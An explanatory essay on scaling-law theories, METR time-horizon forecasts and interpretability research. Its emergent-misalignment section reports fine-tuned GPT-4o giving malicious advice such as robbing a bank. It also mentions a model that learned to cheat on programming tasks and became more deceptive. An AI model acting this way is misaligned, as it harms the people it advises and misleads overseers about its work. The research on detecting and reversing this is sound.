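Looking further back makes the next token less uncertain. Suppose the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^−γ. If the network quickly learns to use everything within its reach, its avoidable loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Doubling the network's reach then takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the results for small transformers, even though the theory has no adjustable parameters to fit to the training curves. Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate γ, so the test isn't completely independent of neural networks, but different architectures gave similar values. The networks'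 useful reach in these tests was only a few tens of tokens, so we don't know whether the theory holds for the largest models.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from how networks are built. They propose that

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures how much training the network has had, m is the length of the list of numbers at each position, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. The first term comes from softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. As the network's predictions become more confident, each round of training improves them less. The second arises because the network represents more features than it has room for, so they interfere with each other. The third arises because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The text affects a, b and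 c but not the exponents. When Liu and Gore let the exponent on training time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, close to the predicted third. They describe their overall view as a hypothesis, and the Pythia evidence on width and depth is weaker.

These theories have different consequences for a developer running out of new text. If loss depends on how precisely the network can estimate correlations, training on the same text again shouldn't help much, because it provides no new sample of the language. Liu and Gore think the main limit is the number of training steps, so developers with enough good and varied text might make further progress by reusing it. The curve alone gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

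Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, but at different stages of training. Exponents derived from the statistics of language fit early training, when a network's predictions are still vague. Later, the predictions become confident and loss falls more steeply, with an exponent near one third. If so, a forecaster who extended the early curve would predict too high a loss, and the mechanism would explain the error.

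The dispute over what causes scaling laws continues. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found scaling laws even when the data contained no power laws, which is evidence against tracing every scaling law to the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in toy models, a single softmax layer with confident outputs is enough to produce a scaling exponent of one third. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a scaling law for a model that predicts each token from the one before it, and say that explanations from first principles remain limited even in simple settings.

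### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect theory of loss, a regulator wouldn't know what a model can do. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often make together. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law when developers use more computation, which is falsifiable because the curve could flatten. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new ability, a defender can always say that the ability requires an even larger model.

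They call the weak hypothesis uninteresting because people care about loss mainly for what it indicates about ability. That seems too harsh, since they also describe how engineers use scaling laws to choose designs on small models before paying for a large one. The weak hypothesis also needs to be stated more carefully than they state it. Everyone expects the loss curve to flatten eventually, because some of language is unpredictable, so a defender could dismiss any flattening as the expected floor unless he had specified its level beforehand.

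The strong hypothesis becomes testable if someone names the ability and the threshold. Du and colleagues came close with their threshold for examination questions, a loss of about 2.2. Anyone could refute this for similar models by training one that did well at a loss of 2.5. The threshold describes when the ability appears without explaining why, so a claim about abilities can be falsifiable without a mechanism. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that we often don't know what a test measures in a machine. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, so psychologists think the parts measure something in common. Language models' scores don't show this pattern, so a high total may mean little. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using varied measures and publishing predictions before the experiment.

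Descriptions of a network's behavior can hold surprisingly well when new abilities appear. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Networks have changed greatly since then, and some have learned to use examples in a prompt, but they are still vulnerable to inputs of this kind. From about 2016, researchers also noticed that a network needs fewer examples of a new task if it has already trained on a lot of other data. Someone who extended that trend far enough could have expected few-shot learning.

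Biologists made a similar bet when they studied viruses that infect bacteria. Many of their colleagues doubted that such simple things could teach them much about animals, but the work helped to found molecular biology. The comparison is imperfect because all life shares an ancestry, and biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they hoped to explain. We also remember the findings that lasted, not the ones that failed. When a finding does carry over to very different systems, there must be a cause, even if people identify it only afterwards.

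### Which growth rate to extend

METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since the series began in 2019, and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a horizon of ten hours, two years at the slower rate would give about 130 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, while the faster rate would give about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half.

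A forecaster first needs to know whether the measurements support the faster rate. A correction that METR published in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Spread over two years, this lengthens the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93. But METR (May 2026) also calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to use results from the strongest models to test the faster rate. For a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, which is between the two rates.

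The next question is what caused the acceleration. If developers switched to a better method of training, growth might slow once they had exploited it. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the faster rate might continue or even increase. Evidence about the cause would come from developers' budgets, methods and staff. A complete account of one model's attention heads wouldn't let anyone predict how much its developer will spend on the next model.

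Knowing a mechanism inside the model could still help. Suppose a model makes mistakes at random, once every five hours on average, and each one ruins its work unless repaired. If it repairs none, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is exp(−t/5), so its time horizon is 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 hours. Developers could double this by halving the rate of mistakes. If the model instead learned to notice and repair 90% of its mistakes, the horizon would rise to about 35 hours, and if it repaired 99%, to about 350, although it would make as many mistakes as before.

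A graph of time horizons doesn't show whether models are making fewer mistakes or getting better at correcting them. If researchers found the parts of a model that detect its errors, they could measure whether those parts were becoming more reliable and whether they worked on longer tasks. That would give a forecaster some reason to expect one of these trends to continue rather than the other. But researchers might learn much of this with less work by planting errors in a model's work and counting how many it corrects.

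### How bad advice about cars produces a villain

Researchers found part of a mechanism for emergent misalignment, a surprising behaviour, within months of first describing it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on a relatively small set of examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. "Emergent" here refers to the unexpected breadth of the misbehaviour, not to the size of the model.

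*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, money and other subjects. The training set for each subject had 6,000 examples, and the test had 44 questions. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

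To find out why, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4o's activity with 2.1 million latents. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added each one to the original model's activity to see whether the model misbehaved. One of the ten latents that stood out responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

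"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a malicious character, because that is one way to make such advice more probable. But this character gives bad advice about everything, so the fine-tuned model also gives bad advice on other subjects.

The mechanism made it possible to detect problems that the behavioural test missed. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already noticeably more active, while the models still scored 0% for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same 44 questions, but other tests showed that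 it had become more deceptive.

We should be careful about calling the 5% result an early warning. The models trained on data with 5% bad examples hadn't misbehaved on the test, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have done so later without more bad data. The latent showed that training was pushing the model in a dangerous direction. A longer test might have revealed rare misbehaviour without looking inside the model.

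The most practical remedy didn't depend on the mechanism either. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model for 35 more steps on just over a hundred examples of secure code, and it almost completely stopped misbehaving. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The persona account helps explain why health advice can repair a model that bad code has damaged, but someone could have discovered the remedy by trial and error.

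Later research supports and extends the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights are public. By strengthening single features, they got aligned models to misbehave up to 62% of the time, and they could also return misaligned models to near normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer could use this to decide which documents to examine or remove, but could not do so from a misbehaviour score alone.

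*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such predictions could be very useful to developers even if the earlier activity doesn't help cause the later behavior.

Heap and colleagues' study of random networks shows that a plausible description of a latent is weak evidence. The steering experiments are much better evidence because they changed behaviour in both directions, but they leave the mechanism incomplete. Several other latents, many of them connected with sarcasm, also produced misbehaviour, and no single latent matched the full pattern in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues say that finding how the latents interact may require studying circuits. Their case was also easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour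 to look for and compared models before and after brief training.

### Which research deserves priority

People who agree about this evidence can still disagree about how much effort to put into finding mechanisms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025) that people need to understand what happens inside AI systems before the systems become extremely powerful. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in the same year that the search for mechanisms has produced little of practical value for the effort spent, and that systems this complex probably have no short explanation in terms of small parts. They would prefer researchers to start from larger patterns of activity.

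In the case of emergent misalignment, researchers found an internal cause that helped them detect a danger, as Amodei would hope. But the cause is a broad pattern of activity, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than a circuit of identified parts would be.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also changed direction in 2025. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda and his colleagues advocate a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose a specific problem and measure progress on tasks that stand in for it. Reverse-engineering the model is no longer the only aim.

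Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research partly by the decisions it informs. They call research actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They want researchers to say exactly what the action is, test it, and compare it with simpler methods such as prompting or fine-tuning. By this standard, researchers should compare monitoring the toxic persona with asking another language model to check the training examples for bad advice.

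Interpretability methods have often done worse than simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than methods based on the models' internals. They also give examples where interpretability succeeded. Induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that an older family of networks lacked, and Orgad and colleagues say this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer member of that family. Other researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

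In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. About three-quarters said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, but 44% didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good, and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. The sample is small, and people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer. Most respondents had used methods that score the parts of an input by importance, so the survey provides little evidence about explanations based on circuits.

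Regulators have a particular reason to want mechanistic explanations, because they may need evidence that a model will not do something. Behavioural tests can show that a model deceives people, but a model that passes them could still deceive people later. A researcher who understood how a model decided what to say might be able to rule out some kinds of deception. Orgad and colleagues admit that this problem is largely unsolved even for models with public weights. The weights of many leading models are secret, so outside researchers can't try most mechanistic methods on them.

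David Bau, a neural network researcher, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which findings will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree, and don't require every project to have an immediate use. Their standard is separate from the question of whether a capability has an explanation. A latent that reliably predicted misbehaviour would be worth monitoring even if the explanation involving malicious characters were wrong. Gao and Gao's account of how models label sentences could be correct without ever influencing a developer's decision.
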